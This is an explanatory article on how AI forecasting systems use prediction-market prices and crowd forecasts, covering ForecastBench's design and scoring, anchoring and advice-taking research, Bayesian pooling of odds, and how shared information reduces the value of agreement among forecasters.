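# Anchoring on prediction-market prices and crowd forecasts in AI forecasting

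## What does an AI forecaster see before it answers, and how is it scored?

An AI forecaster is a language model, or a larger system containing language models, that assigns probabilities to future events. Researchers test these systems on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by a given date. Many of these questions already have a crowd forecast, a single number that pools the estimates of traders who bet on the event or of people who posted probabilities on a forecasting website. AI forecasters often see that number before they give their own.

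This makes their answers hard to interpret. If the crowd forecast is 29% and a model answers 30%, the model may have weighed the evidence and reached a similar estimate, or it may have taken the crowd's number and adjusted it slightly. Anchoring, a term from the psychology of judgement, means letting a number influence an estimate more than the information it carries justifies. Deference means adopting the crowd's estimate because it is the crowd's, which can be sensible. Most of the direct evidence on what AI forecasters do comes from ForecastBench, a public test that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run since 2024.

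### One question from start to finish

In May 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether a politician in a G20 country would claim, before 2025, to have lost a major election because of a deepfake, which is a synthetic image, video or recording that imitates a real person. The rules counted only elections with more than three million votes. The question is binary, meaning that it resolves to yes or no, and a forecast is the probability of yes.

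*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reproduces the question as the study's human participants saw it. On 12 July 2024, ForecastBench copied the question's background text, rules, dates and web address for a round of forecasts due on 21 July. It also recorded the Metaculus users' estimate that day, which was 29%. A crowd forecast recorded this way is called the question's freeze value.

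The model then receives a prompt. The simplest version from 2024 describes the model as an expert superforecaster (a person selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts), gives the question and its background, and requires the model to always answer with a number between 0 and 1. In a longer "scratchpad" version, the model follows seven steps. It restates the question, lists reasons for no and rates their strength, does the same for yes, weighs the two lists, writes down an initial probability, checks it for over- or underconfidence, and gives a final number. The text the model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace.

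The researchers reveal the crowd's number by adding only the freeze value and a short explanation of it to either prompt. For the deepfake question, the explanation on the human survey page was "The community prediction." Asking the same model the same question with and without this addition creates a revealed and a withheld condition.

Karger and colleagues list all the fields in the question file, and none gives the number of people behind the estimate or the volume of trading, which a careful human would want to know. From the file alone, a model cannot distinguish a 29% based on a dozen casual guesses from a 29% based on thousands of considered ones.

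Competitive systems in 2026 work with much more than this file. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the leading entry, built by the company Cassi AI. Its software writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

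The question resolves later, when the platform declares the outcome, and only then can anyone compare the forecast with what happened.

### Where the crowd's number comes from

ForecastBench uses "market question" for any question it takes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus or the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People produce the forecasts on these platforms in quite different ways.

On a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the contract costs 0.29 and a trader puts the chance at 40%. If she is right, each contract earns her 0.11 on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks 29% is too high sells, which pushes it down. The market price is the price at which they stop, and observers read it as a probability.

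Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Nobody stakes money, so a user with excellent information cannot move the prediction further by betting more. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also pools stated probabilities.

A market price is more trustworthy when it takes a lot of money to move and traders can profit well from correcting it. In a liquid market, many orders wait on both sides, so a single mistaken trader barely moves the price and others quickly profit from the mistake. In a thinly traded market, a small purchase can shift the price by several points, and the error may last for days because nobody is looking. Play-money markets such as Manifold give traders a weaker incentive to research a question because they win only points, though reputation also motivates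 people. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, but it is a reason not to treat 29% on Manifold and 29% on a busy Polymarket contract as equivalent evidence.

Karger and colleagues partly accounted for this by selecting market questions with high levels of human activity, because such questions tend to be better. But they also aimed to sample equal numbers of questions from each source, so a platform's share of a round does not depend on the depth of its markets.

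ForecastBench used another method for its superforecaster median, a one-off survey. In July 2024 the researchers recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and assigned each of them 20 questions. The superforecasters worked alone for about half that time, then saw one another's forecasts and reasons and could discuss them. Each question received at least three forecasts, and about eight on average, and the median became the benchmark's human standard. The paper also reports a median from 500 members of the public, with about 49 answers per question. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the comparison, objected in an April 2026 post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the superforecasters did not work in teams. That objection is too strong because the survey included a group stage, but eight people per question is a small panel by the company's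 own standards.

The human forecasts on market questions, including the superforecaster median, were not independent of the other crowds, because the survey showed participants another crowd's forecast before they answered. The survey page for the deepfake question, for example, displayed the Metaculus figure as "Last recorded value: 29.0%".

### Two prices and two leaderboards

ForecastBench now issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions. A program writes the other 250, the dataset questions, from templates and public data series, such as whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a given date or whether riots in the Philippines will increase. Dataset questions also carry freeze values, but these are measurements. The value for the weather station at Abbeville was 17.95 degrees, which a model can hardly copy when it must answer with a probability.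 Copying is a problem for market questions, which make up half of the overall score because ForecastBench weights the two categories equally.

The crowd's number is out of date by the time AI forecasters see it because of the timetable. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the system draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due. Karger and colleagues explain that the gap exists because a human survey takes time to build and run. The question file goes public at midnight at the start of the due date, and teams have 24 hours to submit. Scoring begins after 14 days, and an entry joins the main leaderboard after 50 days.

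Each market question has two relevant prices. The freeze value is the price in the file, usually ten days old. The due-date price is the price on the platform on the day forecasts are due, which ForecastBench later uses to judge how hard the question was. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the two on 3,175 resolved questions. The due-date price had an error score of 0.0767 and the freeze value 0.0843, where lower is better. The due-date price would be expected to do better, since it usually reflects ten more days of news. Dominus is a pseudonymous forum author, and the analysis has not been peer reviewed, but it uses public data and comes with code.

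*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the two main leaderboards ForecastBench has kept since its relaunch in October 2025. The baseline board withholds the crowd forecast and allows no search, extra tools or special training, to isolate what the model can do on its own. The tournament board permits any method, and FRI's own entries on it receive the freeze value. The split is useful because some models given the freeze value simply copied it. Outside teams on the tournament board also get the freeze value, in the question file, but they do not publish their prompts, so readers cannot assume they used it. A preliminary board for recent entries covers only dataset questions and has no bearing on crowd-following.

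FRI may retire the baseline board. Dominus reports that FRI spoke of plans to do so in answer to questions. The board was still running in August 2026, when Dominus compared the files that FRI published daily for both boards. FRI's July post lists a new superforecaster round, revised dataset questions and questions about ranges of values as changes coming in autumn 2026, but the list does not mention the baseline board.

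### From a probability to a score

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7 squared). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. ForecastBench averages these scores over many questions.

Squaring has a purpose. Let p be the probability a forecaster really holds and f the one she reports. Her expected score is

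p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero only when f equals p. Any other forecast makes the expected score worse, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so even someone whose 70% is exactly right should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

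Most readers find squared probabilities hard to interpret, so ForecastBench has used the Brier Index as its headline score since March 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on ten questions and seven of the events happen. Her mean Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, which gives an index of only 54.2 even though she is perfectly calibrated. The index is therefore not a percentage of correct answers. Kučinskas and colleagues give the reverse case of someone who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every one that does not. That forecaster is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

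Unlike the Brier score from which it is converted, the index is not strictly proper. On a single question it depends on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so a person who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 58 points for forecasting 70% and 70 points for forecasting 100%. The index's designers, Kučinskas and colleagues, first claimed that it was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026 after a reader pointed out the error. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains that the leaderboard's ranking is unaffected. The conversion itself does not change the ranking, because a lower mean Brier score always gives a higher index.

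Forecasters answer different questions in different rounds, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from its Brier score. For market questions on the tournament board, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. For dataset questions and the whole baseline board, it comes from a statistical model that separates question difficulty from forecaster skill.

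Karger and colleagues included unresolved market questions in their 2024 scores. They scored each forecast on these questions by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, reasonably expecting crowd forecasts to move closer to the truth as the resolution date approached. This may be adequate for a rough early ranking, but only resolved questions can show whether a model adds anything to the crowd, because on unresolved ones a forecast scores better the closer it is to the crowd's.

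### Why the answer has to lie in the future

Karger and colleagues rejected the quicker method of testing models on past events because the answers may be in a model's training data. Developers' stated training cut-off dates are estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the ForecastBench results, also says that using unresolved questions removes this risk.

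Testing a model on events that are still open also makes it easier to judge how it uses the crowd's forecast. Suppose the market had said 29%, the event happened, and a model with the outcome somewhere in its training data answered 80%. Its departure from the crowd would look like insight but come from memory. A price taken after the event has already moved to 0 or 1, so following it amounts to looking up the answer. While the event is still open, the crowd's estimate may be wrong, the model has no better access to the outcome than the traders have, and a forecast that departs from the price can turn out more or less accurate than the price.

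Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders already consider the outcome nearly certain. On those questions, a model that reasons well and a model that copies the price will usually submit similar forecasts, so the outcome will rarely distinguish them.

Forecasts can also take years to score. One Metaculus question in the benchmark, on whether a single variety will stop dominating world banana exports, stays open until the end of 2034. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters faced in July 2024, Dominus could count 57 as resolved in August 2026. Good Judgment notes that the benchmark's resolved questions tend to have short horizons, so they provide evidence about following the crowd mostly for the near future.

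## When is following the crowd's number good judgement, and when is it an error?

A model that sees a crowd forecast of 29% and answers 30% has copied the forecast, in the sense that the two numbers are almost identical. Copying in this sense can have several causes. The model may have repeated the number without considering the question, deferred to the crowd because it had good reason to think the crowd was better informed, or anchored on the number. It may also have reached 30% by its own analysis, in which case it would have given the same answer without seeing the forecast.

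Changing the prompt helps distinguish between these explanations. If the prompt shows 60% instead of 29%, a model that relies on its own analysis still answers about 30%, while the others move towards 60%. If the prompt also says that a random number generator produced the 60%, a model that was deferring for good reason returns to its own estimate, because the number no longer comes from a crowd. An anchored model stays some way above its own estimate, and one that merely repeats numbers still answers 60%. Real behaviour can mix these patterns, and a single forecast is almost never enough to tell them apart.

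### Experiments on anchoring and advice

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic anchoring experiment. Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

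A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the number it lands on should not have influenced the estimates at all. But a 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the estimates, over a third as large.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. ForecastBench's scratchpad prompt has the model write down an initial probability before its final one, which creates a similar starting point even when the model isn't shown the crowd's number.

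Research on advice uses a different set-up. A participant makes an initial estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. Researchers measure the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

A forecaster who starts at 80%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 65% has given the advice a weight of (65 − 80) / (60 − 80) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

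People usually move less than halfway toward an adviser's opinion. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that participants tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, though some pooled estimates are nearer 0.4. They also point out that an average can mislead, because people may decline advice, adopt it or compromise. An average of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice outright while the rest ignore it. The same ambiguity arises with a model, which might shift slightly on every question, or copy the price on some and not move on others.

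Participants in these experiments take little advice on average, which many psychologists regard as a mistake because participants would earn more if they took more. A doctoral thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues instead that some caution may be sensible, because people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where trusting others too readily can be very harmful.

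People also take advice that they should ignore. *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports four experiments in which participants moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. The shift remained after the researchers controlled for deliberate use of the advice. So the same person can give too little weight to good advice and too much to worthless advice. For example, a weight of 0.2 is probably too low for a well-informed adviser's estimate, but giving that weight to a number from a spun wheel is anchoring.

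Advisers can be anchored too. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of an organisational behaviour journal, summarises research in which people who gave their own number when asking for advice made less accurate final decisions. The experiments had nearly 7,000 participants, according to another summary, *How To Avoid Anchors And Get Truly Independent Advice*. In one experiment, people consulted six advisers about the height of a building. Someone who shows a model the market price and asks for a second opinion is doing much the same thing.

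Being influenced by an informative number is not in itself an error. The blogger Collins (2025) makes this point in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discussing a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants used a statistical model to help predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters said the model was 85% accurate, then reversed some of its predictions, which reduced its accuracy in the test to 58%. When participants followed the wrong predictions, Rastogi and colleagues called it anchoring bias. Collins objects that people who believe a source is 85% accurate should usually follow it. He would treat the source's answer as a prior, a starting probability that further evidence can change. In his reading, the measures that made participants less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones.

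### How much should the price count?

Suppose a model and the traders in a market would both forecast 50% before seeing any evidence. The market price is now 60%, and the model would forecast 80% from its own evidence alone. What should the model forecast once it sees the price?

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and an 80% chance is odds of 4.

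If the traders have all the model's evidence and more, the right answer is 60%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple case. Two people share what they know and agree on a probability. One then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing new. When the first returns with a new probability, the second should adopt it. In the market example, the price already reflects the model's evidence. The traders' additional evidence must have pointed towards no, strongly enough to bring the odds down from 4 to 1.5.

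Now suppose that the traders and the model have entirely separate evidence, meaning that once the outcome is fixed, one body of evidence has no bearing on the other. Under Bayes' rule, the model should then multiply the odds, which gives 1.5 × 4 = 6, or a probability of 6/7, about 86%. This is higher than either starting estimate because both bodies of evidence favour yes, an effect Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. In another of their examples, two doctors are 97% and 96% confident of the same thing, and multiplying the odds gives 99.8%, since it is very unlikely that both have badly misjudged the case. The method works even though neither doctor has explained her reasons, which makes it useful with market prices, since they come without reasons. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes it as effectively adding the other person's evidence to one's own.

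Most real cases fall somewhere between full overlap and none. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derived a rule for them. For two forecasters who agree on what their shared evidence supports, it amounts to

combined odds = (price odds × model odds) / shared odds,

where the shared odds are those that the common evidence would support by itself. The multiplication counts the common evidence twice, so the division removes it once. The rest of each side's evidence must still be independent.

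| What the traders and the model share | Shared odds | Combined odds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the even starting point | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| A news report that alone supports 67% | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| All of the model's evidence | 4 | 1.5 | 60% |

The combined forecast also depends on the starting probability. If similar events happen only 20% of the time and both the traders and the model started from that figure, the shared odds are 0.25 and the combined odds are 24, or a probability of 96%. Both forecasts must then reflect strong evidence for yes, since they ended up so far above 20%.

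The distance between a forecast and the market price cannot by itself show whether the forecaster reasoned well. If a model's initial estimate is 80% and the price is 60%, a final answer of 60% is exactly right if the price already contains the model's evidence, but 26 points too low if that evidence is separate. Weight on advice, the fraction of the gap to the advice that a forecaster closes, has the same limitation. A forecaster who correctly moves from 80% to 86% after seeing 60% has a weight of about −0.3, as if she had rejected the advice, although she made full use of it. Researchers often record these negative weights as zero.

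Averaging the model's forecast with the crowd's isn't a safe compromise either. An average of 60% and 80% can never exceed 80%, and Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging can be defended as a procedure for a group but not as a way of tracking the evidence. A model may need to change its forecast even when the crowd agrees with it. If it independently reaches 60% and then finds that the price is also 60%, the odds multiply to 2.25 and the right answer is about 69%, so staying at 60% underuses the evidence.

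Agreement with a crowd can also rise while accuracy falls. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested models' forecasts of company earnings per share with and without the consensus of professional analysts. With the consensus, the proportion of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the average error against reported earnings also rose. Closer agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of better forecasting. The result alone does not establish anchoring, which depends on how accurate the consensus was and how the models used it.

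### Four hard cases

A recorded market price can go stale. ForecastBench records prices ten days before forecasts are due, and a court ruling might arrive in between. A model that stays near the old price despite the ruling is anchored. But traders may have expected the ruling and priced it in, so only the surprising part is new information.

The absence of news can matter too. Suppose a price of 29% refers to an event that must happen within 20 days, with the same chance on each day. If ten days pass without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining ten is 1 − √0.71, or about 16%. A model that still answers 29% has failed to account for the days that have passed. But a model that cannot search, and whose training data end months before the freeze date, has no information newer than the price. It is reasonable for that model to defer almost completely to the price, perhaps adjusting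 for the time elapsed.

The price displayed on an illiquid market may not reflect a crowd's judgement. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that a Manifold market without any bets shows the probability its creator set when opening it, which is 50% by default. A price of 50% may therefore mean only that the creator kept the default, whereas on a busy market it means that traders consider the evidence balanced.

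If a model at 80% averages its forecast with an empty market's starting price of 50%, the result falls to 65%, even though nobody has traded on that price. Multiplying odds leaves the forecast at 80%, because 50% is odds of 1. If the market's creator had entered 90% instead, multiplying odds would also shift the forecast, so that price should get no more weight than one person's guess.

ForecastBench selects for active questions, so it should contain few inactive markets, but its question file does not report trading volume. A model that has only the file must assume that a price is as reliable as prices from that source usually are. If the price later proves poor, the model may still have been right to defer to it, because its decision should be judged by what it had reason to believe at the time.

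A model can check a market price and have good reason to leave it unchanged. Suppose the price is 60%, and a model searches for news, finds three relevant articles, notices that all three appeared before the price was recorded, and answers 60%. Its reasoning is sound, since traders had every opportunity to read the same articles. Another model answers 60% without searching. Their forecasts are identical on this question but would differ on one where a search turns up something new.

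So the word "copying" should only describe the output. To call the first model's answer an error, a critic would have to show that the model had evidence the traders lacked, or that it would have stayed at 60% whatever it found.

A researcher might replace the real price with a random 70% and still call it the community prediction. The number carries no information, so any movement towards it looks like anchoring by the standard of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. But the model cannot detect that the label is false. Collins's objection applies, because it is reasonable to trust a credible description of a source even when the description is a lie. The definition of anchoring therefore has to refer to the information that the forecaster has reason to think a number carries.

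Falsely labelling a number a "community prediction" mainly tests how much a model trusts crowds. A better test for anchoring would tell the model that the number is random, as was apparent from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, or useless, as Schultze and colleagues did. Any remaining pull on the forecast is then anchoring, and the extra pull under the "community prediction" label measures deference. The false label doesn't always excuse a model for following the number. If the model has clear evidence that the event has already failed to happen, a supposed crowd forecast of 70% should make it doubt the label.

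### The case for deferring to the price

Prices are usually accurate, and forecasters who depart from them often do worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier research in which prediction markets often matched or beat polls on the same questions. It also notes that prices are hard to read as probabilities when traders hold different beliefs, because the price may not equal their average belief.

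On ForecastBench, copying the crowd's number takes little effort and scores well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the freeze value, the crowd forecast supplied with each market question, the most powerful single input for those questions. It reports that submitting this value unchanged gives a Brier Index of about 81.5. The score depends heavily on the question set, and comes to about 71 on the resolved questions that Dominus examined.

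*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can make a good price worse by adjusting it. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, on 856 contracts from Kalshi, an exchange that employs one of the study's authors. The contracts were on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. The model had news and the transcript of the company's previous call. Its Brier score was 0.1991 without the price, 0.1674 with the price added as extra context, and 0.1470 when it was told to treat the price as a prior and update it. The price alone scored 0.1402, so the model would have done better in every condition by submitting the price unchanged.

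Collins sees the same problem in people. In data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could override ten of a statistical model's forecasts made those forecasts less accurate. He concludes that people more often move too far from a good anchor than stay too close to it.

A forecaster who always copies the market price tells a trader or policy analyst who already has that price nothing new, though the copied number may be useful to a reader who has never looked at the market. Deference also depends on other people doing research, because new information would never reach the price if every trader deferred to it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that even seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd less diverse and its combined estimate worse.

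A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still improve accuracy when combined with it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by the developers of the forecasting system it evaluates, compared the system with prices on a set of liquid markets. The prices were more accurate, but the best weighted combination of the two gave about a third of the weight to the system's forecasts and was more accurate than either source alone. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gain from combining the two. A mixture of 70% price and 30% updated model forecast scored 0.1392, only 0.001 better than the price, which is too little to rely on from one type of contract.

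Whether a model should follow the price seems to depend partly on how far the price is from 50%. Kim and colleagues looked at the 70 contracts on which the price and the updated model forecast fell on opposite sides of 50%. When the price was between 50% and 60%, the model was closer to the truth in 17 of 30 cases. When it was above 70%, the model was closer in 1 of 14. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different set of markets: models competed best when prices were near 50% and worst when the consensus was strong. These results are small or only descriptive, but they suggest that a model needs much better evidence to depart from a price of 90% than from one of 55%.

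## What does agreement show when every forecaster has seen the same number?

Ten models answer a question whose market price is 30%, and all ten forecasts fall between 28% and 32%. If each model worked from its own evidence, this agreement makes 30% more credible than one model's answer would, because the group is far off only when ten separate mistakes point the same way, which is unlikely. But a single mistake in the market price is enough to put the whole group far off if all ten started from that price.

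The same agreement can imply very different probabilities, depending on whether the forecasters had separate evidence or repeated the same price. Suppose ten models each started at 50% and moved to 30% on evidence that the others lacked. Multiplying their odds, which is correct for separate evidence, gives a probability of about 0.02%. If all ten repeated a price of 30%, the right answer is still 30%. Most groups fall somewhere between these two cases.

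### A model of forecasters who share a price

Suppose each forecaster averages the price with a private estimate, the probability it would have given without the price:

forecast = w × price + (1 − w) × private estimate.

Here w is the weight on advice, where the advice is the price. An error is how far the price or a private estimate is above or below the probability that all the available evidence would support. Assume that everyone uses the same w, and that these errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance, σ².

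The variances of independent errors add, so a forecast's error has variance (w² + (1 − w)²)σ². Any two forecasts have only the price's error in common, which gives them a covariance of w²σ². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between their errors:

ρ = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

This is 0.5 when forecasters give the price half the weight, and 0.94 when they give it 80%.

An average of n such forecasts is as accurate as an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts of the same individual quality. Statisticians call the result of this formula the effective number. Ten forecasts correlated at 0.94 are equivalent to 1.06 independent ones, so the last nine add almost nothing. Adding more forecasters barely helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At w = 0.5, for example, even a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

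| Weight on the price (w) | Error variance of one forecast | Correlation of errors | Effective number out of ten | Error variance of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | 0 | 10 | 0.10σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.68σ² | 0.06 | 6.5 | 0.10σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.50σ² | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.28σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.68σ² | 0.94 | 1.1 | 0.64σ² |

The assumption of equal variance favours the models, since a busy market is usually more accurate than a single model. If the price's error variance is a quarter of a private estimate's, a forecaster minimises its own error by giving the price 80% of the weight. The correlation is then 0.8, and ten forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Their agreement is hardly better evidence than one forecast, even though each forecaster has given the price the right weight.

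The model's least realistic assumption is that private estimates are independent. Language models train on much of the same text, and those that search often find the same articles. If the errors in their private estimates have a correlation of 0.5, ten models that have never seen the price provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Withholding the price therefore removes only one of the causes of agreement.

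### How every forecast can improve while the average gets worse

As w rises from 0 to 0.5 in the table, each forecast's error variance halves, but the error variance of the average nearly triples.

A company is about to report earnings of 100 cents per share. One analyst estimates 92 and the other 106, so their average is 99. Both then see a published figure of 96 and move halfway towards it, to 94 and 101. The first analyst's error falls from 8 cents to 6, and the second's from 6 to 1. But their average is now 97.5, so its error has grown from 1 cent to 2.5. The original errors were on opposite sides of the true figure and mostly cancelled out, but the published figure introduced an error that both analysts now share.

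An identity keeps track of the trade-off:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Before the analysts saw the figure, this was 50 − 49 = 1. Afterwards it was 18.5 − 12.25 = 6.25. Individual errors shrank a great deal, but diversity shrank more.

Spreading forecasts out does not necessarily make their average more accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* points out that the identity's three terms cannot vary independently, and cites forecasting data in which groups with more spread had larger collective errors. Adding random noise to forecasts increases diversity but raises the average squared error by at least as much.

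Palley and Soll describe the difficulty as a problem of shared information. An average counts what everybody knows once for each person who knows it. In the model with w = 0.5, the average of ten forecasts gives the price half the weight and each private estimate 5%, although the price is no more accurate than any of them. The best combination would give all eleven numbers equal weight, about 9% each.

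Forecasters who give the price a weight of only 0.2 are individually less accurate than those who give it 0.5, but the average of a group of ten who all use 0.2 is much more accurate than the average of ten who all use 0.5. This complicates the usual criticism of people who take too little advice.

### When forecasters follow one another

Information can be lost faster when people answer in sequence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the extreme case in 1992 as an information cascade. In a simple version, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see every earlier choice, but not the clues behind those choices.

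If the first two people choose the same option, the third should join them even when her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Others then can't infer her clue from her choice, so the fourth person and everyone after him face the same calculation. If the first two people choose differently, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the third. If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is balanced, the queue settles on the wrong option with probability 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%. Adding more people to the queue does not reduce this risk, whereas a majority vote among 101 people who had not seen one another's choices would almost never be wrong.

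Complete cascades should be rarer when people give numbers. Someone who sees a consensus of 60% and has weak evidence for yes can answer 62%, and others can then use the information in that small change. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) makes this point about forecasts of company earnings. A model that copies the price exactly loses this advantage, since its answer would be the same whatever private information it had.

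Early forecasters can still have too much influence. In Da and Huang's mathematical model, each person averages a private estimate with the running consensus. If three people do this, giving the two equal weight, the first person's private estimate makes up 62.5% of the final consensus and the third's only 17%, so an early mistake is hard to correct. On ForecastBench, teams submit within the same 24 hours and have little chance to follow one another, but the freeze value influences them much as a first forecast would.

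### Experiments that hid other people's estimates

The laboratory evidence that crowds become less accurate when people see each other's answers is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing.

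When students could see others' answers, their estimates converged and the group's collective error fell slightly. But the true value moved from the middle of the group's estimates towards the edge, while the students grew more confident. An observer who took the tight cluster as a sign of reliability would therefore have been misled.

Even the slight improvement may have come from Lorenz and colleagues' choice of which average to show the students. They showed the arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses can inflate, but measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean. On the murder question, the true number was 198, and the students' first estimates had an arithmetic mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, so showing them the arithmetic mean pulled low estimates up toward the truth.

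*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a continuing dispute over such results, since other people's answers can also steer someone away from a wild guess. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that whether this influence helps or hurts depends on how accurate and diverse the crowd is to begin with. If the two analysts had seen a published figure of 101 instead of 96, for example, moving halfway towards it would have brought their average to exactly 100.

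*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) offers better evidence on forecasting, from a field experiment with Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Users could originally open a page with the current consensus and one another's forecasts, and the site's records showed who had kept it open for more than five seconds before forecasting.

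For 2,127 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015, Da and Huang compared the average forecast of users who had looked at other users' forecasts with the average of those who had not. The average of those who had not looked was more accurate 59% of the time, although their individual forecasts were usually slightly worse. But users chose whether to look, and those who looked may have known less to begin with.

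In 2015 the researchers therefore hid the page from randomly selected users on randomly selected stocks. They paired each "blind" forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the page. The final sample had 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each. Individual blind forecasts were again less accurate, by about a fifth of a cent, but their average was closer to the reported earnings in 62 of the 103 cases.

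This supports the model, but less strongly than the paper suggests. Da and Huang give a p-value below 0.0001, but a plain sign test on 62 wins out of 103 gives about 0.02. The blind users were also not fully independent, because they could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. The experiment therefore measured the effect of hiding one crowd's number while still showing another's.

In a pilot covering 13 of the announcements, users made a blind forecast and could revise it once the page reappeared. Da and Huang report that the blind average beat the revised one ten times, lost twice and tied once. Many of the margins were tiny, such as one hundredth of a cent for Apple. The largest, nearly 3 cents for Gilead, favoured the revised average. Across all 13 announcements, the two averages had almost identical mean absolute errors.

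Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time after the switch. Other changes on the site or in the market over that time may have contributed to the increase.

### Do language models agree even without the price?

Models that have not seen a crowd forecast still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint by Theodor Spiro, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The prompt included the question's title and background but not the community prediction. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. All three overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

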